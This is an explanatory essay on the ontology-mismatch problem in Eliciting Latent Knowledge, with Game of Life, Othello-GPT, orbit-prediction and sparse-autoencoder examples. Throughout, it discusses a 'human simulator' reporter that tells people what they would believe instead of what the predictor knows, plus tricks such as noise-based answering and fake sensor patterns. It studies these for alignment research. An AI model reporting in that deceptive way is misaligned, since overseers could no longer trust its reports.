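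A predictor's concept can look the same as a human one and still differ from it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) separates concepts that only humans have from those that only machines have, and adds that even seemingly shared concepts probably differ on close inspection. For example, a predictor might have a variable that is active whenever there is a diamond on the pedestal, and also whenever there is a good enough fake. Anyone who tested it on ordinary nights would call it the diamond variable and think the translation was trivial, but the translation would be wrong on a night when a good fake had replaced the diamond.

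### What the translation leaves out

Even a correct translation loses information when the predictor's concepts are finer than ours. In the table above, it drops the difference between (2, 3, 1) and (2, 4, 1), which nobody cares about. Christiano gives an example in which the loss could matter more. The AI's model contains bacteria, while the human model has no concept of bacteria, and in it being sick is a basic fact about a person. The intended map turns a detailed description of which bacteria live where into "Alice is sick". Sickness then seems unpredictable to the human, because the translation has removed everything that would explain its course.

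If people lacked even the concept of sickness, Alice's cough would be noise to them. Christiano notes that real people are more flexible, since they can at least think that something odd is making Alice cough. He tentatively concludes that the lost information is not a fundamental danger, reasoning that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand.

Finer concepts can also reveal that a question is unclear. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. The predictor may have complete information about them, but the human concept of sickness doesn't settle whether she counts as sick. The map must still return a human state, so it has to round to "sick" or "not sick". Christiano would prefer an AI that conveyed some of the nuance, although he doesn't think safety requires it.

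A missing concept sometimes makes the relationships between known concepts inconsistent. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which only adding the missing concept can resolve the inconsistency. For instance, people who have only the concept "sick" might learn in one village that a medicine cures the sick and in another that it does nothing for them. The two lessons conflict until somebody distinguishes bacterial from viral infections. Parisini and colleagues detected such conflicts in both synthetic and real data by comparing human concepts with the internal representations of AI models. When they added the missing concept to an interpretable model, its representations of the other concepts shifted to match the AI model's more closely.

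This suggests extending human concepts instead of only translating into them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* similarly recommends inventing new words for machine concepts. In Christiano's notation, both proposals enlarge S so that c discards less. Narrow elicitation doesn't need new concepts for the diamond, because people already have a word for it.

### How training produces a mismatch

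Christiano and colleagues want a solution to ELK to be competitive: training an AI with it should take only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. So they can't wait for human science to catch up with what the predictor has learned with fewer resources by gradient descent. They imagine a future in which biology consists of training large networks that people understand little about, except that they predict well.

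The builder searches for a better model for people to adopt, favouring changes that people find plausible. The builder hopes this will add, say, a better account of transistors while leaving "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best model might drop these variables, or keep their names but change their meanings. Changing the meanings could be worse, because people might go on answering questions without noticing.

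People could still study the finished model, which may be much easier than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and hand us the code, along with a program that renders the simulation as a video of us walking around. Working out the code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts of the running code that correspond to everyday things might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. But they want a solution that works in the worst case, and they can't yet describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model.

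How much a predictor's concepts differ from ours probably depends on its training data. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that people have a highly compressed picture of the world, that their writing reflects this picture, and that language models trained on the writing learn the picture rather than the world itself. If so, we have good reason to expect a language model to acquire our concepts. That reason applies much less to the SmartVault's predictor, which learns from camera footage that people haven't first compressed.

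Training on human text gives the model concepts closer to ours, which makes the intended map easier to learn. The drawback for ELK is that it also gives the model extensive practice at predicting what people would say, which is the skill the human simulator requires.

### Training the predictor to use human concepts

If training causes the mismatch, a different training method might reduce it. In the online discussion of the 2021 report, a reader proposed adding a term to the predictor's loss that rewards human-compatible concepts. The reward might depend on how easily "digital neuroscientists" could make sense of the network. A network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would then score better than one whose neurons match no familiar concepts.

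ARC's main objection was that forbidding the predictor from using alien concepts might not be competitive. If the most efficient way to predict uses those concepts, the restriction makes the predictor worse, and a developer who skips it will get ahead. Changing the reporter is a much smaller burden. If training the reporter takes 10% of the resources needed to train the predictor, doubling that brings it to only 20%, but there is no obvious limit to how much performance a predictor might lose without its best concepts. ARC's researchers accepted that the proposal might work in practice if the loss were small and developers agreed to accept it, but they wanted a method that didn't depend on those conditions.

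They also doubted that anyone could define the reward. A network rewarded for having interesting neurons might develop neurons that look interesting but play no real part in its predictions. To show that the restriction loses nothing, someone would have to prove that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs as well and is about as complex.

Researchers have since measured the drawbacks of some restrictions of this kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training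 loss, and often contained recognisable concepts. For example, one neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones.

At a fixed size, making a model sparser made it less capable, although larger models offered a better trade-off. Gao and colleagues concluded that sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable AI. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training them takes substantially more computation. These results support ARC's objection.

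To avoid this drawback, Gao and colleagues also left an ordinary model as it was and trained a sparse one next to it, with *bridges* that convert each model's internal numbers into the other's at every stage. They ran hybrids, in which one model does part of the computation and the other takes over, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids gave nearly the same output as the original. This method translates between two networks with different internal concepts and restricts only the sparse one. The results are preliminary, and people still have to work out what the sparse model's parts mean.

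The strongest evidence against the objection comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs. The team built a library of over 33,000 human concepts and trained language models to pass their predictions through a layer that represents those concepts. They found a small penalty that stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computing power, and the models' concepts matched human ones better with scale. Their 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

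So a requirement to use human concepts need not become more burdensome as models grow, at least over this range. But this requirement is weaker than the one in the proposal, because the concept layer sits between the main body of the network and its output. The earlier layers must make human concepts available but don't have to reason in them. Madsen and colleagues also note that a fixed set of concepts can't capture everything in the input, so their design adds a channel for whatever the known concepts miss, and alien concepts could end up there.

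The labels are another difficulty. The concept layer learns from an automatic annotator that marks which concepts are present in a passage of text. A similar system for the SmartVault would need labeled footage, and whoever labeled it would mark an undetectable hack as "diamond on the pedestal". The network could then learn a readable concept of what looks like a diamond to the annotator, which is the indirect map again.

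## A world where no concepts are shared: the Game of Life example

Nobody has written down the variables of a predictor that tracks atoms, or the rule that would translate them into "the diamond is on the pedestal". Christiano and colleagues therefore added a second example to their 2021 report, set in the Game of Life, a simulation simple enough to specify completely. The mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* presents an earlier version of the example, which resulted from a week its author spent working with Christiano.

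The world is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step all the cells change at once, depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

These rules are the whole physics of this world, and they leave nothing to chance. A random starting position usually churns for a while and then settles into a few small patterns. One of them is the *glider*, which has five live cells:

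```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal.

### What the predictor tracks and what people see

The predictor in the example has learned the rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over histories, each of which gives the state of every cell at every step. It updates this distribution as observations come in and uses it to forecast later ones.

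People in this world can't see cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects:

| Type | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
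| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves in a straight line, twice as fast as D | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

D is the glider, although people don't know its shape. "Active" and "Stable" cover counts that fit no other category. People use percentages because they can't see the cells; anyone who knew them could work out exactly when a D would appear.

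The two pictures have less in common than this table may suggest. Dennett (1991) points out in *Real Patterns* that nothing moves at the level of cells, because each cell has a fixed place and only switches on and off. Motion appears in descriptions that include gliders, which persist and travel while their shapes change. So the predictor has no variable for a D or for an object that moves.

### Two answers to one question

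Suppose someone asks, "Is there a D here at time T?", where "here" is one of the blocks and T is slightly in the future. Some debris in the block is dying down. The predictor's remaining histories all fit the counts so far, but they differ in what the debris leaves behind. One possibility is a boat, a pattern of five live cells that never changes. In these people's experience, a count that settles at five nearly always means a D, so if they saw that count they would be 95% sure there was a D (the figure is invented).

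| What happens by time T | Predictor's probability | Count in the block | People's confidence that there is a D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debris leaves a glider | 0.6 | Settles at five | 0.95 |
| The debris leaves a boat | 0.3 | Settles at five | 0.95 |
| The debris is still churning | 0.1 | Keeps changing | 0.02 |

The direct translator has a dictionary that gives the cell patterns for each type of object. It looks up the patterns for D, searches the block for them at time T in each history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories where it finds one. It finds one only in the first history, so it answers 0.6.

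The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out how confident people would be after seeing them, and takes the average:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.857, or about 0.86.

It treats the glider and the boat alike because they produce the same counts.

Both reporters give a D a probability above one half, and the predictor is unsure, so this isn't yet a clear failure. But the way the counts fell as the debris died down, which people dismiss as chance, may contain more information. Suppose the predictor uses this information and shifts its probabilities to 0.02 for the glider, 0.97 for the boat and 0.01 for continued churning. The direct translator now answers 0.02, and the human simulator answers 0.94.

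The predictor's later forecasts depend on the difference. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so within about 4,000 steps it would leave the block and raise the count in the next one, while a boat would stay in place. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the count will remain at five, but the reporter is 94% sure of a D, the reporter has failed a clear case.

### Exact patterns in place of shared concepts

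The case is clear because D corresponds to an exact set of cell patterns. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* checks all 512 ways to fill a three-by-three square of cells and finds that, when the surrounding cells are dead, only 16 return after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The direct translator only has to look for these 16 patterns.

The question has a definite answer because the block either contains one of the pictures or doesn't. There is little doubt that the predictor knows the answer, since it had to work out the cells to forecast the counts, and comparing some of them with a picture requires no further inference about the world.

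People who had never seen a cell could still check the dictionary entry. If they applied the three rules to the pattern, they would get five live cells that travel diagonally at the speed they had always observed. The entry would explain what they already believed about Ds. It also wouldn't matter that the predictor had no name for the pattern. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anyone has found that description.

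Type A is slightly less clear-cut, because two patterns in the Game of Life have four live cells and never change: the block, a two-by-two square, and the tub, in which four cells surround an empty one. People who see only counts have never had a reason to distinguish them. If they learned about cells, they would have to decide whether a tub was an A.

### A glider about to collide

Now suppose another object is about to hit the glider at time T. People believe that colliding objects become Active, but they have never had to say at which step this happens.

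More precise definitions of a glider disagree here. Steinhart (2012) goes through seven in *Ontology in the Game of Life*. An early one defines a glider as five live cells in the right arrangement at one instant, which fails because a glider lasts through time. The final one requires a series of stages, each following from the last by the rules, with shapes that belong to the glider's repeating cycle. If we also require the pattern to complete its next four steps, a pattern that something will hit in two steps is already not a glider.

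The direct translator of Christiano and colleagues looks only at the cells at time T. It would answer "yes" until the pattern breaks up, and it would also answer "yes" if churning debris happened to form the pattern for a single step. Someone who knew the state of every cell could defend a different answer in either situation. The question is unclear even though the predictor's knowledge isn't in doubt, so a reporter that gives either answer hasn't failed.

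The doubt rarely lasts long, because there is definitely a D a few steps before the collision and almost always none soon afterwards. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider* also covers every way of filling the 24 cells immediately around a glider. Apart from rotations and reflections, a glider alternates between two shapes. 99.57% of these surroundings destroy the glider when it is in one shape, and 99.87% when it is in the other.

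What follows a collision may not look very Active either. According to the entry on two-glider collisions at *Conway's Game of Life*, an online guide to the simulation, many collisions destroy both gliders and leave nothing. Many others cleanly produce a common object, and only a few make a mess. So people's rule for collisions is only rough, although they might never notice this from the counts.

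### A large pattern that imitates a glider

Suppose someone builds a huge pattern, with no glider in it, that affects the counts exactly as a passing glider would. It adds five live cells to one block, then removes them and adds five to the next. This is equivalent to a hacked camera. The human simulator reports a D, but the direct translator reports none.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* contains a similar deception with more at stake. People send a glider through a region to find out whether it is empty, and they protect the glider's path with thick walls of unchanging cells. An adversary converts part of a wall into "soup" (the earlier version's name for Active), which regulates its own count so that it looks like a wall. The adversary can then get through and disturb the glider while people still believe the wall is intact. The post concludes that an honest answer should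 call this part of the wall "soup", even though people would infer that it isn't.

People have beliefs about where Ds come from and what happens when they collide, and a huge machine imitating a D would soon violate some of these. On any reading that takes those beliefs seriously, the imitation is clearly not a D. One could object that "D" has only ever meant "whatever shifts a count of five along a diagonal", which would make the imitation a D, but that reading ignores these other beliefs. What the predictor knows is also clear, as long as it tracks every cell.

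That condition matters because a predictor with limited computing power might take a shortcut. *The Caterpillar spaceship*, written by one of the pattern's builders, describes a travelling pattern that has 11,967,399 live cells, is 330,721 cells tall, and moves up 102 cells every 270 steps. Streams of gliders inside it help keep it going. A predictor could use the pattern's speed to forecast roughly where the high counts will appear, without calculating what happens inside.

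The starting pattern and the rules determine whether there is a D at a particular point inside the Caterpillar at time T, but the predictor may never have worked this out. Its knowledge is unclear here because it stopped tracking cells. A predictor with a finer ontology than ours can therefore leave less doubt about what it knows than one that has found a convenient summary.

### Questions about "Active"

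No dictionary entry could list all the patterns that count as "Active". People say that Active things grow and shrink at random, but nothing in this world is random. They might replace the word with something exact, such as "doesn't settle down within a thousand steps", but any number they chose would be arbitrary.

Some examples are still easy. The R-pentomino starts with five live cells, like the glider, but keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles, and people would surely call it Active for most of that time. A glider gun, which stays in place and emits gliders at regular intervals forever, is harder. The people in the earlier version of the example can't distinguish guns from soup, which they expect to emit a glider only now and then. If the AI told them that a billion gliders were about to come out of one patch of soup, they would think this practically impossible.

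It is unclear whether a gun is Active. It changes size and emits Ds, as Active things do, but it does so with perfect regularity. The predictor has complete information about the gun, but even a full record of its cells wouldn't settle the question, because people formed the category without knowing that guns existed.

Even so, a catch-all category can support a clear case. People describe Stable things as still, but the soup disguised as a wall is constantly changing, so a reporter that called it Stable would be wrong however people decided to classify guns.

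### When the honest reporter is more complicated

If both reporters do equally well in training, a preference for simple reporters could determine which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to show how this could favour the human simulator, even in a clear case.

They assume that converting cells into counts and checking whether a pattern is present both take very little code. Most of the direct translator's complexity is then in its dictionary, and most of the human simulator's is in its model of how people expect objects to behave. The dictionary entry for a glider is tiny, but the objects people recognise might be much larger patterns. The dictionary has to record each whole pattern, so it grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human model grows more slowly, because a rule such as "it moves diagonally at this speed" needn't get longer when the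 object gets bigger.

Suppose the dictionary entry for an object of n cells takes n bits, and the human model of the object takes 200√n bits. (The square root is an invented example. Christiano and colleagues say only that the human model grows more slowly than n.) The two are the same size at n = 40,000. For an object of a million cells, the dictionary entry takes 1,000,000 bits and the human model takes 200,000.

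A preference for fast reporters might not help. Checking for a pattern means comparing every cell, so the time it takes also grows in proportion to n. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, so the time needed to simulate their reasoning grows more slowly.

The Caterpillar partly supports the comparison. Its pattern is 29 megabytes, while people could describe its movement in one line. But the file compresses to 7 megabytes, and the builders used a program to assemble the pattern from smaller parts. A dictionary could store such a program instead of a list of cells, so the honest reporter's complexity needn't grow in proportion to the pattern's size. The argument shows that the honest reporter could be the more complicated one, but not that it usually would be.

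In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano had already considered a further objection, that the predictor's model and the correct translation together imply most of the human model. In the Game of Life, for example, anyone who knows the rules and the pattern for D can calculate how fast a D moves. Specifying the translation might therefore remove the need to specify people's beliefs separately. Christiano still thought it very plausible that the human simulator would be simpler, since people may have arrived at their model by looking for a simple one that predicts well. He admitted that this argument didn't feel solid and recommended testing it on specific examples.

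If the human simulator is much simpler, it can also add some tricks and still be simpler than the direct translator. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. This seems to favour honesty in the example above, because the direct translator distinguishes the glider from the boat and the human simulator doesn't. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by using the exact arrangement of cells as a source of random numbers. Whenever the count settles at five, it would answer "yes" in 95% of histories and "no" in the rest, regardless of whether there was a glider, and it still wouldn't need the dictionary.

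How clear a case is is therefore separate from how easily training finds the right reporter. If D were a pattern of a million cells, the grid would still either contain it or not, and a predictor that tracked every cell would still have computed the answer. But training that favours simple reporters might produce the human simulator instead. A dictionary small enough to learn easily would remove the right reporter's disadvantage, but people would still have to decide when a colliding glider stops being a D.

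## What trained networks show about differing concepts

In the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues chose the predictor's concepts themselves, so they could also write the dictionary that translates them into ours. A trained network learns its own concepts, and researchers have to search for them in its activations. They have done this mostly in small artificial worlds, where they can check what they find against the true state. Some of these networks have concepts that convert exactly into ours. Others predict well but lack a quantity people would consider essential. In language models, some features look like human concepts but fail on particular inputs.

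### A board described from the mover's side

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of the squares played, each square represented by its own arbitrary symbol, with no description of the board, discs or colours.

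After training, the move the network ranked as most likely was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened on square C5 still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network tracked the board by training probes to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, little better than the 26.7% error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but in a form that no weighted sum could recover.

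Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been looking for the wrong concept. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). The best accuracies in any layer were:

| Probe | What it had to name for each square | Best accuracy |
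|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs or empty | 99.6% |

The conversion between the two descriptions is exact. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then the colour is

c = s × m,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. This also explains why the linear colour probes failed. A weighted sum can add s and m but can't multiply them, so it can't reverse the meaning of "mine" after every move. About half the squares are empty on average, and a probe that recognised these and tossed a coin for the colours would be right about 75% of the time.

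The network's description suits its task because the rules are the same for both players. People had looked for black and white because those are the colours they see on the board. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

### Whether the network uses its board

A probe could read the board from the network's activations even if the network didn't use that information. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until their probe reported a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted a mistake for each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes, while its predictions from the unchanged activations, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. On boards that no legal game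 could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations. Pushing a square from "theirs" towards "mine" left an average of 0.10 mistakes, compared with 2.72 without the push. Pushing an occupied square towards "empty" left an average of 0.02.

So for this network, "Is the disc on C4 black?" is usually a clear case. The question has a definite answer, the network computes and uses that answer, and the reporter needs only one multiplication to translate it. If the reporter answered "white" while the network predicted moves that are legal only with a black disc there, the reporter would be clearly wrong.

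Later work has mostly strengthened this result, with some corrections. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of the board one could guess without working out which discs change colour. A separate predictor, which received only a record of who had placed a disc where and when, named the correct colour or "empty" on 80% of squares. Garg treats such a figure as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

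(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

The linear colour probe scored −0.30, so its accuracy of 74% was no evidence that the network tracked changes of colour. The nonlinear colour probe scored 0.45. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 0.92 against a nearly identical floor, which is strong evidence that the network computed the changes and represented them in those terms.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models of different designs, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features.

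### Positions where the board gives out

The case is less clear towards the end of a game. From about the 30th move, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the network computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and in some positions it never computed the whole board correctly. They suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can find legal moves with simpler rules. It still used its representation of the board, since changing that representation late in the game changed its predictions. But if someone asks about a disc that doesn't affect the legal moves, the network may never have computed the answer.

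Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a similar result with a different test. They gave every Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks a little further on 100 labelled move lists at a time. A network that organised games by board should then give two move lists the same label if they lead to the same board, and often different labels if they lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the design behind most language models) scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

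They then looked for another way the networks might be grouping the games. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the boards they drew often contained errors but allowed the same moves as the true board. For a network trained to predict moves, distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves improves its predictions only if the difference affects a later move.

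A coarser concept like this could leave a predictor without an answer. The finding doesn't overturn the probing results, because Vafa and colleagues tested how networks extend what they have learned to new tasks, while the interventions tested what Othello-GPT used for its original task. A network can track a disc and still make little use of that information when it learns a new task.

The network's training data also matters. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the original Othello-GPT mostly predicted legal moves, although the total probability it gave to illegal moves rose to 7.1% by the 58th move. They contrast it with a version trained on championship games, which earlier work had found to be inconsistent. That version could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Such a network may have no single answer to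 a question about the board, because its answer depends on the moves that led there.

In some networks, a probe can read the right board from the activations although the network doesn't use it to predict moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used specially chosen move sequences to make networks predict illegal moves. Many of these moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read from the same activations. Training the network and the probe together hardly reduced the errors. The faulty predictions didn't depend on the board the probe read, so these cases would fail Christiano and colleagues' criterion that the internal feature must be what lowers the loss.

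### Orbits without a force of gravity

In Othello, people eventually guessed the network's concept. It may be harder to say which human quantity a network represents when several are closely related. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it an indirect record of distance, or a direct record of the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravitation,

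F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² > 0.9999).

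The researchers then trained the network further to report the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points. In a larger test, they trained it to report the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law its answers followed. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

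The comparison model had an advantage. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions reveal how fast the planet accelerates but not how strong the force on it is. But this can't fully explain the poor answers, because in the test on our solar system they remained poor even though the researchers removed the planet's mass by rescaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave the network two true values from each orbit, and again found a nonsensical law.

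In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. The best weighted sum of its internal numbers for an interval recovered the true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. With positions this imprecise, the network could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

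Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up in long forecasts. They then varied how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network that sees only two positions therefore needs something like the acceleration. If it sees a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

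Linear probes found this difference:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw more positions also made better long forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. This fits ARC's worry about making a predictor use concepts that people prefer, since limiting how many positions the network saw made the force appear but also made the forecasts worse.

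"How strong is the sun's pull on this planet?" has a definite answer in these simulations. A network given two positions very probably knows it, since the force can be read from the network and the network needs it to forecast. Whether a network given a hundred positions knows it is unclear. In Liu and colleagues' data the sun always has the same mass and sits at the origin, so the pull on each unit of the planet's mass depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. Anyone could work out the force from that position, but the network may never do so. If its reporter gave the wrong force, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had failed to report something the network knew. They would have less reason to disagree about a wrong answer to "Is the orbit nearly circular?"

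The same question about the same orbits can therefore be clear for one network and unclear for another. The network with a hundred positions also has familiar concepts. Its ellipses come from a good human theory, though not the one the researchers were looking for.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, show that teaching a network to report quantities humans use doesn't have to worsen its predictions. They trained transformers to predict the next position in an orbit while also reporting physical quantities such as angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. Training with angular momentum improved the forecasts, even though the part of the network that reported it wasn't used to make them. But better reporting of a physical quantity didn't guarantee more reliable long forecasts. The method also needs correct labels, which the simulator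 supplied.

A failure on one test doesn't prove that a concept is absent. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) revisits the problem by intervening on the activations and finds that the transformer does use a learned map to navigate. It argues that neither good behaviour nor an accurate internal map is enough on its own to establish how a transformer models its world.

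### Features with holes in them

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to look for. A popular alternative, the sparse autoencoder, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. People then look at which inputs switch on each entry, called a *latent*, and guess what it represents.

Training a sparse autoencoder to use few latents can leave gaps in what each latent covers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Every mention of India is also a mention of Asia, so representing a mention of India would normally take two latents. The autoencoder can use just one if its "India" latent also encodes "Asia" and the other latent covers only "Asia except India". Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

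The same can happen with the first letters of words, as in this invented example:

| Word | Latents active without absorption | Latents active with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| sun | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| song | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| snake | "starts with S", "snake" | "snake" |

Suppose the activations for "snake" are the sum of a "starts with S" direction and a "snake" direction. A single latent that points along this sum reproduces the activations perfectly. The autoencoder then uses one fewer latent without losing accuracy, but anyone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will conclude that "snake" doesn't start with S.

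*A is for Absorption* (2024) compared linear probes with the latents of many autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models. Some latents seemed to track the first letters of words, but none of the autoencoders identified the letters as well as the probe did. In autoencoders that used very few latents at a time, the letter latents tended to be right when active but missed many words, while using more latents reduced the misses but made the letter latents activate on more wrong words. In a case study, the letter latent did not activate on a word, and another latent carried its first-letter information to the model's output.

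*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes the latents that absorption produces as "gerrymandered", like electoral districts with contrived boundaries. Its absorption test uses only words whose first letter the linear probe classifies correctly, and checks whether the main latents for that letter fail to capture it fully while other latents make up the difference. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of related concepts.

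In these cases, the question "Does this word start with S?" has a clear answer inside the language model, because a linear probe can read it and, in the case study, the output depended on it. The autoencoder's description of the model is incomplete. This differs from a predictor whose own diamond variable is also active for a good fake. If the vault's owner used a latent that seemed to mean "the diamond is on the pedestal", it might be inactive whenever a more specific latent, such as "the diamond under evening light", was active instead. The owner would get a false alarm even though the predictor had represented the diamond correctly.

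Absorption also counts against the idea that these dictionaries can identify a network's *canonical units*, a single correct list of its basic concepts. Whether an autoencoder has one clear latent for a letter depends strongly on how many latents it may use at a time. Othello-GPT represents the board linearly and demonstrably uses that representation, but even this is hard to recover with sparse autoencoders. In a 2024 report cited by Cao and colleagues, they found only 9 of 180 features of the board. Cao and colleagues themselves tried eight kinds of autoencoder on Othello-GPT to see whether its activations reveal illegal moves. Several improved on the raw activations, and the best raised the chance of ranking an illegal move above a legal one from about 68% to 75%. If the choice of autoencoder changes what people can read from the network, the latents are at least partly a product of that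 choice.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

The mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours might shrink as AI improved if all capable networks ended up with the same concepts and people had them too. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which says that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and texts are different projections of one reality, and models trained on either come to represent that reality's underlying statistical structure.

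Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. One measure is the fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that two models share. If four of the ten photographs nearest to a picture of a dog in one model are also among the ten nearest in the other, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items to test whether the overall layout is the same.

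*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found two ways such scores can rise without real convergence. Wider networks, with more numbers in each layer, can get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, while two with 48 layers have 2,304, so chance alone gives the deeper models a higher best score. To correct for both effects, the study shuffled the items to see what scores unrelated representations would get. After the correction, the growing agreement about the overall layout largely disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

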